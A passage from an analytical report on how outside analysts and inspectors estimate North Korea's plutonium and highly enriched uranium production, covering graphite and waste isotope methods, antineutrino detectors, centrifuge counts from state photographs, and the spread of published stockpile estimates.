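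Kang's result, which looks much more precise, comes from a test on simulated data. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute simulated boron ratios for 200 locations in a quarter of the core, and Kang used them to estimate a total of 42.84 kg. This was 1.1 per cent more than the 42.39 kg in the institute's own simulation, which shows that Kang's simpler model and three-dimensional fit add little error. Both figures depend on the same assumed design and fuel history, so their agreement does not show how accurate the method would be at the real reactor.

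Kang's assumption that the same fuel stayed in the reactor from 1985 to 2007 is deliberately false, since the operators replaced it twice. Because the plutonium yield falls as burnup rises, three separate cores would have held about 45 kg in total by Park and Hong's yields, compared with Kang's 42 kg. Ignoring the refuelling would therefore cause an error of about 6 per cent. According to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *A Graphite Isotope Ratio Method* (2004), analysts do not need a detailed operating history, but having one can reduce the uncertainty.

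### What reprocessing waste could show

Graphite records all the neutrons the reactor has produced, but not when the operators changed the fuel. Reprocessing waste contains fission products from each core, and their isotope ratios depend on how long and at what power the operators irradiated the fuel.

Jung, Bosse and Göttsche (2025), in *Reconstructing North Korea's Plutonium Production History with Bayesian Inference-Based Reprocessing Waste Analysis*, tested whether inspectors could infer past plutonium production from a sample of mixed waste from several cores. They used Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of values considered possible, called the prior, and gives more weight to those that best predict the measurements. The result is an updated set of probabilities called the posterior.

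Jung, Figueroa and Göttsche (2024), in *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste*, had earlier tested the method on 600 simulated, unmixed samples from three types of reactor, one modelled on the 5 MWe reactor. It misidentified the reactor type only once and was undecided once. With mixed waste from two cores, however, it sometimes failed when burnup was below about 3,000 MWd/t, and every core at Yongbyon was well below that. For the 2025 study, the researchers therefore chose eight new isotope ratios that respond better to low burnup, including pairs of barium, europium and gadolinium isotopes. They assumed a 5 per cent error in each ratio.

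One study simulated a tank containing waste from five cores and then tried to infer each core's burnup and the time since its discharge. It repeated the inference with three different priors.

| Prior | Result for burnup |
|---|---|
| Realistic ranges from the known operating history | Little change for most cores; a clear peak only for the 1986–1994 core |
| Much wider ranges | Clear peaks near the true value for all five cores |
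| Ranges entirely above the true values | Probability piles up at the lower limit |

The last case shows how inspectors could detect a false declaration. If they used the falsely declared values as the prior, the probability would pile up at one end of the range, suggesting that the true value lies beyond it. The false burnup in this test was too high, whereas a state hiding plutonium would be more likely to declare one that was too low. The probability should then pile up towards the upper limit, but Jung and colleagues did not report testing this.

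The realistic ranges correspond to about 68–89 kg of plutonium by Albright's formula, and with them the samples would confirm the existing estimate without narrowing it much. The method also failed to determine when the operators had discharged each core, whichever prior the researchers used.

It did better at estimating how many cores the reactor had used. Jung and colleagues simulated one history in which the first core stayed in the reactor until 1994, and another in which the operators replaced all of it in 1989. For each history, they compared a five-core model with a six-core model by leaving out one isotope ratio at a time and checking how well each model predicted it from the others. The correct model predicted the omitted ratios better in both cases.

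This could help resolve the dispute over the 1989 shutdown, but the researchers have so far tested only whether it can distinguish a full discharge from none, and a partial discharge is also possible. They assumed that every discharged core was the same size and that all its waste went into one tank. At Yongbyon, inspectors would first have to find all the waste, some of which may be at the sites North Korea refused to let the IAEA sample.

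The researchers combined the two models, weighted by their scores, into a single plutonium estimate. The true totals fell well within the estimated ranges, although the peaks were slightly off. The researchers plotted these estimates but gave no margin in kilograms, and they claim only that the approach could reduce the uncertainty. They suggest using waste and graphite together, because a declaration would be more credible if two independent methods agreed with it.

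### What antineutrinos could have shown in 1994

Antineutrinos are particles with almost no mass that hardly interact with matter, so a reactor operator has no practical way to block them. Each fission leads to about six of them. They can be detected with scintillator, a material that gives off light when a particle deposits energy in it. A detector with 5 tonnes of scintillator, placed 20 metres from a reactor, would register about 5,000 antineutrinos a year for each megawatt of reactor heat (Christensen and colleagues). At that distance, it could monitor the 5 MWe reactor from outside the reactor building. A real detector would miss some of these antineutrinos and would need to be larger, but it should still weigh less than 10 tonnes and fit in a standard shipping container.

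After the 1989 shutdown, such a detector would have registered about 110 antineutrinos a day if the reactor ran at the 8 MW implied by North Korea's figures, and about 250 a day at the 18 MW that a fresh core would have needed. A few days of data would have distinguished the two if background signals, such as those from cosmic rays, were low. But inspectors did not arrive until 1992, too late to measure the reactor's power in the first years after the shutdown.

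A detector installed later could still have given information about the fuel. Fission of uranium-235 produces about 50 per cent more detectable antineutrinos than fission of plutonium-239, and uranium's antineutrinos have higher energies on average (Bernstein, Bowden and colleagues, *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security*, 2019). If plutonium's share of the fissions rose from zero to 10 per cent, the count would fall by about 3 per cent. A small drop in power would lower the count just as much, so analysts would also have to measure the antineutrinos' energies. They could then compare the plutonium in the core with the amount expected from the declared history.

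Christensen and colleagues examined four ways of using detectors, given the access that the IAEA actually had. They concluded that two independent methods would have detected a second core, if there had been one, with very high confidence. Neither method would have required inspectors to track each fuel rod, so the hurried unloading in 1994 would have done less damage to the investigation.

This is a calculation about equipment that nobody installed. Soviet physicists had already used a detector of about 1 m³ to measure the power of a reactor at Rovno to within 2.5 per cent of the operator's heat measurements, but that reactor was far more powerful. Christensen and colleagues find that detectors could meet the IAEA's goals for many reactors of 100 to 1,000 MWth. The ELWR is at the bottom of this range, and the 5 MWe reactor is below it.

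Detecting hidden waste is harder. Most fission products decay too quickly to help, and the antineutrinos from old waste have at most about 3 MeV of energy, not far above the 1.8 MeV needed to trigger the usual detectors. Bernstein and colleagues express the required effort in tonne-years, the detector's mass multiplied by the time it runs.

| Distance from the waste | Effort needed | Time with a 5-tonne detector |
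|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 1–2 tonne-years | 2–5 months |
| 100 m | 50–200 tonne-years | 10–40 years |

The signal at 100 metres is a sixteenth as strong as at 25 metres, while the background stays the same, which is why the required time rises so steeply. Inspectors would need to know roughly where the waste was and place the detector right beside it. They could have done this at the suspected waste building near the Radiochemical Laboratory only with North Korea's agreement. Bernstein and colleagues consider monitoring nearby reactors feasible now, but think finding waste will require further research.

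### From production to the material North Korea still holds

Even a perfect graphite measurement would show only how much plutonium one reactor had made. To calculate how much plutonium metal North Korea had left by 2020, de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt subtract about 15 kg for losses and 22 kg for nuclear tests. Together these are almost half of the 77 kg produced, and the graphite contains no evidence of either. Measuring the waste could help show how much fuel the operators had reprocessed, but not how much plutonium they had put into a weapon or hidden.

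Kang cites two press reports on North Korea's 2008 plutonium declaration. According to one, North Korea declared a stock of 37 kg, and according to the other, it declared 30.8 kg separated, of which it had used 2 kg in its first test. A graphite sample could not show which report was right, because it would give an estimate of total production, which also includes plutonium lost in processing and plutonium still in the spent fuel.

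The ELWR has no graphite moderator, but Fetter also proposed measuring nickel isotopes in a reactor's steel parts, which would give the ELWR's fluence too. But it is almost impossible to tell from the fluence whether a reactor made plutonium or tritium, and North Korea may want the ELWR for tritium. Inspectors could only check whether the declared amounts of both were consistent with the measurement.

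Enrichment plants also leave a record in their depleted uranium, known as tails. Fetter calculated that the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-234 in tails is 10–12 per cent higher if the plant made weapon-grade HEU than if it made ordinary reactor fuel. But the natural share of uranium-234 can vary by more than 10 per cent between ores, so inspectors would need to know the composition of the original uranium.

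A state with a small programme could also hide the tails. Making 25 kg of HEU at 93 per cent, enough for one weapon, leaves about 4.5 tonnes of tails if they still contain 0.2 per cent uranium-235. One large American storage tank holds about 14 tonnes, so the state could remove the record of that production by hiding a single container. To hide the record of plutonium production, it would have to replace the graphite in the reactor.

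## From centrifuge halls to kilograms of enriched uranium

For a centrifuge plant, outside analysts have nothing like a reactor's heat to measure. They estimate how many machines fit into a building, and then how much HEU that many machines could make:

machines = floor area ÷ floor area per machine

HEU (kg per year) = machines × SWU per machine per year × share of the year in operation ÷ SWU per kilogram of HEU

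Analysts can measure floor area fairly well from satellite images. For everything else, they depend on one guided tour, a few sets of photographs that North Korea chose to publish, purchase records and physics. The errors multiply, so an analyst who overestimates the number of machines, the output per machine and the operating time by 20 per cent each will overestimate the HEU by 73 per cent.

### Separative work per kilogram

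Physics determines the last number in the chain, the SWU needed for each kilogram of HEU, better than any of the others. An enrichment plant divides its feed into a product, which contains more uranium-235 than the feed, and tails, which contain less. Because the plant neither creates nor destroys uranium-235,

feed ÷ product = (x<sub>p</sub> − x<sub>t</sub>) ÷ (x<sub>f</sub> − x<sub>t</sub>)

where x is the share of uranium-235 in the product (p), the tails (t) and the feed (f). For 90 per cent HEU made from natural uranium, with 0.3 per cent uranium-235 left in the tails, this gives

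(0.9 − 0.003) ÷ (0.00711 − 0.003) ≈ 218

The plant therefore needs 218 kg of natural uranium for each kilogram of HEU, and the other 217 kg ends up as tails. The separative work depends on a value function,

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

which is zero for an equal mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either one. The work is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

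SWU = product × V(x<sub>p</sub>) + tails × V(x<sub>t</sub>) − feed × V(x<sub>f</sub>)

1 × 1.76 + 217.2 × 5.771 − 218.2 × 4.869 ≈ 193

Operators can save separative work by leaving more uranium-235 in the tails, but then they need more natural uranium.

| Uranium-235 in tails | Natural uranium per kg of HEU | SWU per kg of HEU | HEU from 50,000 SWU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 per cent | 176 kg | 227 | 220 kg |
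| 0.25 per cent | 195 kg | 208 | 240 kg |
| 0.3 per cent | 218 kg | 193 | 259 kg |
| 0.35 per cent | 248 kg | 181 | 277 kg |

*Analysis of the DPRK's Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Kurbanbekov, Woo and Chirayath, 2019) gives HEU outputs for the last three cases that differ from these by less than 1 per cent.

The main estimates for North Korea use rates higher than 193 SWU per kilogram. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) uses about 216, which is what the formula gives for 93 per cent HEU with 0.25 per cent tails. VERTIC, a British non-profit that specialises in verifying arms agreements, estimates a national capacity of 90,900 SWU and 375 kg of HEU a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). That is about 242 SWU per kilogram, which would fit tails of 0.17 per cent, or tails of 0.3 per cent in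 a plant that wastes a fifth of its separative work. The same 90,900 SWU would yield 421 kg at CNS's rate and 471 kg at 193 SWU per kilogram. The difference between 375 and 471 kg is almost four weapons a year at Hecker's 25 kg each.

Most of the separative work in making HEU goes into the early stages of enrichment. Making 1 kg of HEU first requires about 32 kg of uranium enriched to 3.5 per cent, which takes about 139 of the 193 SWU. A hall that produces only reactor-grade uranium can therefore do nearly three-quarters of the enrichment work for a weapon. VERTIC's *Understanding North Korean Uranium Enrichment* (2025) found that the cascades visible in state photographs look like known designs for low-enriched uranium. VERTIC notes that North Korea could still have HEU cascades that it has not shown, or pass enriched uranium through the same cascades again. Reusing the cascades could waste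 some separative work, which may be one reason for a rate as high as 242.

### Why images show capacity at best

Hecker told 38 North in 2021 that enrichment is very difficult to estimate because centrifuge plants have such small signatures. A modern commercial plant uses roughly 50 kilowatt-hours of electricity per SWU. Even if North Korea's centrifuges use twice as much, an 8,000 SWU-per-year hall would draw less than 0.1 MW on average. Almost all of that power becomes heat, about a two-hundredth of what the 5 MWe reactor releases at full power.

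Deliveries are also easy to miss. 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020) calculated that a plant with 5,000–6,000 centrifuges would need 40 to 60 transfers of uranium cylinders a year, about one a week. A commercial satellite that photographs the site every few days would probably miss the truck.

The new building at Yongbyon shows how much analysts can learn from imagery alone. Beyond Parallel's *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon Complete* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, traces its construction from the first excavations in mid-December 2024. The exterior was largely finished by June 2025, and by April 2026 the site had a line of electricity pylons, cooling units, fuel tanks and a probable standby generator. These features are consistent with an enrichment plant, but the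 images did not show any centrifuges.

Before the photographs of June 2026, Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said that the building would significantly increase capacity but that any increase in production was "not easy to calculate" without a visit (Dawn, *North Korea boosting ability to make nuclear arms*). The photographs helped, but in its August 2026 report the IAEA still could not confirm how many centrifuges each cascade contained, how well they performed or how much of the time they ran (Financial News, 2026).

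### The 2010 visit and the output of one machine

Almost every estimate of North Korea's enrichment capacity uses numbers from a single tour. On 12 November 2010, Hecker, John Lewis and Robert Carlin, a former State Department analyst, saw a centrifuge hall at Yongbyon. Their hosts said it held 2,000 centrifuges with a total capacity of 8,000 SWU a year, or 4 SWU each. They also said it was enriching uranium to 3.5 per cent on average and leaving 0.27 per cent in the tails.

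These claims are at least consistent with one another. With those tails, a kilogram of 3.5 per cent uranium takes about 4.6 SWU, so the hall could have made about 1.7 tonnes a year. Hecker estimated that it could make up to 2 tonnes a year, or up to 40 kg of HEU if the operators rearranged the cascades.

Hecker could not establish that the centrifuges were running. Albright and Walrond (2012), in *North Korea’s Estimated Stocks of Plutonium and Weapon-Grade Uranium*, note that he did not report hearing the hum of the equipment that drives them, although the piping was attached. The building had contained no centrifuges when American experts left Yongbyon in April 2009. Hecker's group concluded that North Korea could not have built such a hall in 19 months without first operating cascades elsewhere.

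By 2013, satellite images showed that the building had doubled in size, so analysts doubled their estimate to 4,000 machines. Later photographs suggest that this was slightly too low. The second hall is more tightly packed than the first, and CNS now counts 4,592 machines in the two.

The figure of 4 SWU per machine is harder to check. A centrifuge's output depends on the length and speed of its rotor, the spinning tube inside the casing, and a stronger material allows a higher speed. The hosts said the rotors were made of maraging steel, a very strong alloy. Carlin and Hecker warn in 38 North's *A Closer Look at North Korea’s Enrichment Capabilities and What It Means* (2024) that if the rotors were aluminium, like those in Iran's first centrifuges, estimates that assume 4 SWU would be four times too high.

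A visitor cannot easily tell a P1 centrifuge from the more capable P2 by eye. The P1 is Pakistan's early design, which Iran copied, while North Korea's machines resemble the P2. A centrifuge expert told Albright and Walrond that the casings of the two differ in diameter by only about 15 mm. They are also hard to tell apart in photographs, which show the casings and not the rotors.

Trade records support the higher figure. CNS finds 4 SWU consistent with customs data on parts that North Korea imported in the early 2000s, and European intelligence officials told Albright and Walrond that North Korea was buying raw materials suitable for maraging steel. However, *North Korea's Long Path to Uranium* (Heinonen, 2020) suggests that the country may have had to use weaker materials, which would reduce output. VERTIC's assumed range of 3.7–4.7 SWU seems reasonable, but it does not cover the possibility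 that the hosts were wrong about the steel.

The machines may also have improved. Carlin and Hecker noticed many more small pipes in photographs from September 2024 than they had seen in 2010. They think these are cooling coils, which faster rotors made of composite material might need. But they expected only a modest gain per machine, because the new machines were not longer than the old ones and Iran had struggled to get better results from composites.

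Analysts know little about operating time. Hecker says centrifuges run almost continuously, and the photographs give this some support. 38 North's *First Look at North Korea’s Uranium Enrichment Capabilities* (2024) identified vibration sensors and fast-acting valves on each machine, which isolate a failing centrifuge before it damages its neighbours. But machines wear out, and even in a good programme operators must replace 5–10 per cent of them each year, which is at least 200 in a plant with 4,000 machines. If replacements arrive late, the hall produces less than its capacity, with no visible change outside the building.

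### Does Kangson enrich uranium?

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, to which CNS belongs, publicly identified Kangson as an enrichment plant in 2018. They pointed to its size, its perimeter wall, a monument suggesting that the leadership had visited, and melting snow on the roof. The melted snow was weak evidence, because snow had also melted there in January 2003, when workers were still fitting out the interior.

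In December 2020, 38 North argued that Kangson more likely made centrifuge parts. The windows suggested an upper storey with a concrete floor, an odd place for centrifuges because each usually stands on a pad weighing several hundred kilograms. The building seemed to have no air-conditioning units, and the site lacked workshops for maintaining centrifuges. A United Nations panel had also reported that governments monitoring Kangson had not seen any transfers of uranium cylinders. A few months later, Hecker said he was not convinced that Kangson was an enrichment plant either, though he was sure that North Korea had at least one other plant outside Yongbyon.

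Later evidence has weakened several of these objections. In September 2024, state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un in a centrifuge hall that was not the one Hecker had seen. Carlin and Hecker thought it was almost certainly outside Yongbyon but considered the location disputed. CNS identified it as Kangson. In March 2026 the IAEA said that the new building at Yongbyon resembled Kangson in its power supply and cooling capacity, so Kangson evidently does have substantial cooling. The photographs of June 2026 showed centrifuges on both floors of that building, so North Korea is willing to put them on an upper storey.

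The missing cylinder transfers remain unexplained. Kangson is still very probably an enrichment plant, and the IAEA now refers to it as one, but no outsiders have inspected it. As a reason for caution, Beyond Parallel cites Kumchang-ni, an underground site that American officials suspected was nuclear until an inspection in 1999.

The dispute also shows that floor area alone is unreliable for estimating centrifuge numbers. In 2018 Albright suggested that Kangson might hold 6,000 to 12,000 centrifuges, according to Kurbanbekov and colleagues. 38 North's 2020 article put the building's capacity at 5,000 to 6,000, and CNS reduced the number to 3,936 after studying the photographs.

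### Counting machines in state photographs

CNS based its count from machine spacing on the images from September 2024 and others from January 2025 that it attributes to Yongbyon. It assumes 164 machines per cascade and found that eight cascades fit side by side in less than 15 metres in the second Yongbyon hall.

| Hall | Completed | Cascades | Machines | Floor area per machine | HEU per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
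| Kangson, main hall | 2003 | 24 | 3,936 | 0.7 m² | 73 kg |
| Yongbyon, first hall | 2010 | 12 | 1,968 | 0.6 m² | 37 kg |
| Yongbyon, second hall | 2013 | 16 | 2,624 | 0.5 m² | 49 kg |
| Yongbyon, annex | 2022 | 12 | 1,968 | 0.6 m² | 37 kg |
| Kangson, annex | 2024 | 12 | 1,968 | 0.6 m² | 37 kg |
| Total | | 76 | 12,464 | | 232 kg |

The figure for the first Yongbyon hall agrees well with the 2,000 machines that Hecker's hosts claimed in 2010. VERTIC's 2025 report gives a total of 10,000–13,000 machines.

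The two groups' annual figures for these older plants are also close. VERTIC's estimate is about 215 kg, since The Asia Business Daily's *North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Capacity Could Increase by 75%* and other reports attribute 160 of the 375 kg to the new building. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both groups apparently start from the same number of machines, based on the same state photographs. VERTIC's total of 90,900 SWU is almost exactly what CNS's 12,464 older machines and VERTIC's own count for the new building would produce at 4.2 SWU each, the middle of VERTIC's range. VERTIC assumes slightly more output per machine than CNS and more work per kilogram, and these differences largely cancel.

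### The hall shown in June 2026

Photographs from Kim's visit in June 2026 show the interior of the new Yongbyon building. Analysts agree that it has about 28 cascades, but their counts of the centrifuges differ by a factor of two. 38 North's *North Korea's Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026) cites one expert's count of some 4,600, or 164 per cascade. VERTIC counts 9,184, or 328 per cascade, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Jaewoo Shin for VERTIC*. In 2025, CNS estimated that 4,592 centrifuges in this building would make 85 kg of HEU a year, while VERTIC expects about 160 kg.

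Because 328 is exactly twice 164, the disagreement is probably about what counts as one cascade. In CNS's counts, cascades lie end to end in pairs along the length of a hall. For example, the second Yongbyon hall is wide enough for eight cascades side by side, so it holds sixteen. CNS could see only the outside of the new building when it studied it in June 2025. It measured a central hall 95 metres long and 24 metres wide, and in one of its three scenarios, a single floor held 28 cascades in 14 rows of two.

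The photographs revealed a second floor of machines. If both floors have 14 rows running the full length of the hall, the building contains 28 rows of 328 machines each. VERTIC would then be counting each row as one cascade, while CNS would count it as two.

The floor area supports VERTIC's count. Two floors of 95 by 24 metres total 4,560 m². With 4,592 machines, each would have about 1 m², much more than in any of the older halls. With 9,184, each would have 0.5 m², the same as in the second Yongbyon hall. The lower count is still possible if part of one floor is empty or if the upper floor's supports take up a lot of space.

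The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* reports that the IAEA's figure of up to 28 cascades refers to cascades of the type in the photographs. The agency has not confirmed how many centrifuges each of these cascades contains, so the figure does not settle the question.

Kim gave a further clue when he said that the country's capacity to produce weapons-grade material had "more than doubled" between 2021 and 2025. By CNS's figures, North Korea had 8,528 centrifuges at the start of that period. Adding the machines in the two annexes and 4,592 in the new building gives exactly twice as many. If the new building holds 9,184, the total is two and a half times as many. Kim's claim fits the higher count slightly better, but he had good reason to exaggerate and may have been counting other plants too.

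The number of machines matters more for the new building's estimated output than most of the other assumptions do.

| Assumptions | HEU per year with 4,592 machines | HEU per year with 9,184 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 4 SWU per machine, 216 SWU per kg (CNS's rates) | 85 kg | 170 kg |
| 4.2 SWU per machine, 242 SWU per kg (VERTIC's rates) | 80 kg | 159 kg |
| 4.7 SWU per machine, 193 SWU per kg | 112 kg | 224 kg |
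| 1 SWU per machine (aluminium rotors), 216 SWU per kg | 21 kg | 43 kg |

Only the rotor material could change the result more. All of these figures assume that every machine runs all year.

If the main building at Kangson also has centrifuges on two floors, the estimates for the older plants are too low. CNS assumed a single floor when it estimated 3,936 machines there, so a second floor with as many machines would add another 73 kg a year.

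### Estimates from procurement

Analysts can also estimate capacity from the materials a state buys, a method that covers even plants nobody has found. A Stanford team including Hecker calculated how likely North Korea was to have bought or made enough of the key centrifuge materials, and from this derived a probable capacity for the whole country. In 2021, Hecker put that capacity at about 175 kg of HEU a year.

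CNS's table gives 159 kg for the three halls that existed at the time. The two estimates agree to within about 10 per cent. Because one started from purchases and the other from photographs, their agreement is better evidence than the agreement between CNS and VERTIC. It also makes a large additional plant in 2021 less likely. But both methods assume 4 SWU per machine, so both would be wrong by the same factor if the rotors were aluminium.

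Earlier procurement estimates varied more. A European intelligence agency told Albright and Walrond that North Korea had spent ten years seeking enough goods for 10,000 centrifuges, mostly through private companies in China. In the same year, according to Kurbanbekov and colleagues, Heinonen inferred from purchases that the country was seeking parts for 5,000 more centrifuges and spares for another 900. Purchases show what a state is trying to build, but some goods go into spare parts or failed machines, and some orders never arrive.

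Albright and Walrond used the purchases to work through several scenarios, with either one centrifuge plant or two, and assumed that each plant would gain 1,000 machines a year from 2014. North Korea might have made almost no HEU by the end of 2011 if Yongbyon was its only plant, but it could have had enough for a dozen weapons if there was a second. The estimate for that date depended far more on whether a hidden plant existed than on how well the known one performed.

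### How much uranium the mines can supply

North Korea gets the natural uranium for its centrifuges from the mine and mill at Pyongsan. The *Editors' Note* in a 2021 issue of *Science & Global Security* summarises a satellite study of the mill by Park, McNulty and colleagues. They estimated that the mill could process at most 360,000 tonnes of ore a year and extract about 90 tonnes of uranium, which would be enough for both a new core for the 5 MWe reactor and about 100 kg of HEU. The mill seemed to be running well below this limit.

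When the study appeared, it was reasonable to conclude that North Korea did not need a second mill, but the expansion since then has changed the calculation. At VERTIC's estimated capacity of 375 kg a year, the centrifuges would need about 82 tonnes of natural uranium a year with 0.3 per cent tails, or 66 tonnes with 0.2 per cent. The 5 MWe reactor uses another 50 tonnes for each core, or about 17 tonnes a year if a core lasts three years. Together they would need between 83 and 99 tonnes a year, about as much as the mill could produce at full capacity. To run all the centrifuges continuously on natural uranium, North Korea would have to increase production, use stored uranium from earlier years or open another mill.

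The mill is likely to limit production long before the ore runs out, since some sources put the country's total ore at 26 million tonnes. Kurbanbekov and colleagues assume 4 million tonnes of usable ore containing 0.1 per cent uranium, which would provide 4,000 tonnes of uranium and last for decades. This estimate may be too optimistic. Beyond Parallel cites a Hungarian diplomatic report from 1979 that gave grades of 0.26 and 0.086 per cent for two North Korean mines, but the figures for the Pyongsan mill imply that it extracts uranium equal to only 0.025 per cent of the ore's weight. At that rate, 4 million tonnes would yield 1,000 tonnes of uranium, enough for about 11 years at the mill's maximum output.

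### Enriched uranium for reactor fuel

The ELWR needs about 4 tonnes of 3.5 per cent enriched uranium for its first core, which takes roughly 17,000 SWU. The centrifuges that Hecker saw in 2010 would have needed about two years to produce that fuel. In Albright and Walrond's single-plant scenario, fuelling the reactor used almost all of North Korea's enrichment capacity, so how much HEU the country could make depended largely on whether it would run the ELWR.

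Park and Glaser estimate that running the ELWR as a power reactor takes 7,100–10,700 SWU a year. That is more than the 2010 hall could comfortably spare, but only 8–12 per cent of VERTIC's current national total. At CNS's rate, the same enrichment work could instead produce 33–50 kg of HEU a year. 38 North mentions a nuclear-powered submarine as another possible future use for enriched uranium.

### Capacity by November 2026

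CNS's estimates for the new building and the older plants add up to a national capacity of 317 kg of HEU a year, compared with VERTIC's 375 kg. Both are estimates of what the known halls could produce if every machine worked and none made reactor fuel. Actual production in 2026 was probably much lower, since the new building opened only in June and Open Nuclear Network's output estimate for it applies only if it is fully operational.

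The Kangson annex may have stood for a year or more before it produced anything. North Korea built it in 2024, and CNS included 37 kg from it in the national total of 232 kg in June 2025. In August 2026, the IAEA reported signs of operation only since that January. If so, the annex contributed nothing in 2025, and the total was about a fifth too high for that year.

An extension to the original Yongbyon plant, which the IAEA reported in November 2026, will complicate the estimate further. According to The Straits Times, Grossi told the agency's board that work began in mid-September, so the builders finished the outside in about six weeks. If the extension holds 12 cascades, like each of the two earlier annexes in CNS's table, it could add about 37 kg a year. If North Korea takes as long to equip it as it did at Kangson, the extension may not produce anything before late 2027.

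## Published stockpile totals and how wide the error bands stayed

North Korea's stock depends on how much its plants could make in a year and how they have run over more than two decades. Several analysts have published cumulative totals. Dividing the upper end of an error band by its lower end shows how wide the band is relative to the amount. For example, a band of 50–100 kg has a ratio of 2.

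### Plutonium produced and plutonium left

North Korea had separated about 63 kg of plutonium by the end of 2022, according to Albright (2023), in *North Korean Nuclear Weapons Arsenal*. His band runs from 56 to 70 kg, so the top is about 1.3 times the bottom. He calculated it with a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each uncertain input, works out the result and repeats this thousands of times. Nine in ten results fell within the band. This makes the band statistical, but its accuracy depends on the input ranges, which Albright had to choose himself.

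His figure is for production. Sulgiye Park (2023) estimates that 63–82 kg had been produced by October 2023 and about 19 kg used, presumably in nuclear tests, which leaves an inventory of 44–63 kg. Subtracting the same amount from both ends of the range raises the ratio of the high estimate to the low one from 1.3 to 1.4.

The 25–48 kg that Hecker gave 38 North in 2021 is also an inventory. Adding back Park's 19 kg gives production of 44–67 kg, which overlaps with Albright's band, starting at 56 kg, even without an allowance for processing losses. If the inventory were mistaken for production, the two estimates would appear to contradict each other.

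In an appendix to *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda's (2026) survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the International Panel on Fissile Materials puts North Korea's plutonium at 0.04 tonnes at the start of 2025, a rounded figure that could mean anything from 35 to 45 kg. The panel mentions a "stock" of 37 kg that North Korea reportedly declared in 2008. However, Albright (2015) reports in *North Korean Plutonium and Weapon-Grade Uranium Inventories* that, according to a source, 37–38 kg was all the plutonium North Korea said it had separated, and 31–32 kg remained after losses and the first test. The panel's estimate allows for all six tests, including the first, so the panel probably treats the 37 kg as total production despite calling it a "stock".

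| Estimate | As of | Quantity | Plutonium | Upper ÷ lower | Kind of band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and Hong | End of 2019 | Production | 47–77 kg | 1.6 | Scenarios |
| de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt | 2020 | Production | 67–87 kg | 1.3 | Scenarios |
| Albright | End of 2022 | Production | 56–70 kg | 1.3 | Statistical |
| Albright | End of 2014 | Inventory | 30–34 kg | 1.1 | Expert judgement |
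| Hecker, in 38 North | 2021 | Inventory | 25–48 kg | 1.9 | Expert judgement |
| International Panel, in Kristensen and Korda | Start of 2025 | Inventory | about 40 kg | – | Single figure |

Albright's band for 2014 is the narrowest because it leaves out the oldest dispute, over whether North Korea hid plutonium before 1992. He started from the country's declaration but said the true stock could be 10–30 per cent larger. With that allowance, the band would be 30–44 kg and its ratio about 1.5.

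The National Committee on North Korea's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program* gives a range of 20–60 kg for recent stockpile estimates. Some of that spread probably comes from different dates and definitions.

### Highly enriched uranium

The difference between production and inventory matters less for HEU. Even if each of North Korea's six nuclear tests had used 25 kg of HEU, they would have consumed 150 kg in total, less than a tenth of what Albright thinks the country had made by the end of 2022.

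| Estimate | As of | Quantity | HEU | Upper ÷ lower | Kind of band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | End of 2014 | Inventory | 100–240 kg | 2.4 | Medians of two scenarios |
| Hecker, in 38 North | End of 2020 | Inventory | 600–950 kg | 1.6 | Probabilistic model and judgement |
| Albright | End of 2022 | Production | 1,425–2,185 kg | 1.5 | Statistical |
| VERTIC | End of 2023 | Production | 280–2,100 kg | 7.5 | Several scenarios |
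| International Panel, in Kristensen and Korda | Start of 2025 | Inventory | 330–1,860 kg | 5.6 | Outside estimates, extrapolated |
| VERTIC | End of 2025 | Production | "up to" 1,800–2,600 kg | 1.4 | One set of scenarios |

Hecker said that plutonium production could be estimated "quite accurately" but called every estimate of North Korea's enrichment capacity "highly uncertain". His HEU band nevertheless has a lower ratio than his plutonium band, 1.6 compared with 1.9. The plutonium band is wider mainly because it describes an inventory. Adding Park's 19 kg back to both ends reduces its ratio to 1.5.

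Comparing different analysts' HEU estimates shows the uncertainty better than any one analyst's error band does. Hecker estimated a stockpile of 600–950 kg and production of 175 kg a year, which would bring the total to 950–1,300 kg by the end of 2022. Albright's band for that date starts at 1,425 kg, so the two bands do not overlap, even though both analysts published fairly narrow ones.

They agreed more closely on annual capacity than on history. Albright assumed 4,000–6,000 centrifuges for at least part of 2006 to 2010, 6,000–8,000 from 2010 to 2015, and 7,000–10,000 from 2015 to 2022. The table applies CNS's rates, 4 SWU per machine and 216 SWU per kilogram, to the middle of each range.

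| Period | Machines | HEU per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2009 | 5,000 | 93 kg | 370 kg |
| 2010–2014 | 7,000 | 130 kg | 648 kg |
| 2015–2022 | 8,500 | 157 kg | 1,259 kg |
| Sum | | | about 2,280 kg |

Albright's median of 1,770 kg is 22 per cent lower, presumably because he assumed that the plants ran inefficiently and made some reactor fuel. His production estimate for the latest period, 157 kg a year, is close to Hecker's 175 kg. But at 175 kg a year, Hecker's stock would take only 3.4 to 5.4 years to produce, while Albright's would take ten.

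Albright had also changed his view of the early years. His 2015 estimate for the end of 2014, assuming North Korea had two centrifuge plants, had a median of 240 kg and a standard deviation of 73 kg. His later assumptions imply about 500 kg from 2010–2014 alone, after the same 22 per cent reduction. Even if the known plant at Yongbyon made only reactor fuel in those years, the other plant would have made about 360 kg. The standard deviation covered uncertainty about how well the assumed plants worked, but not the possibility that he had assumed too few centrifuges.

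### How photographs narrowed the HEU band

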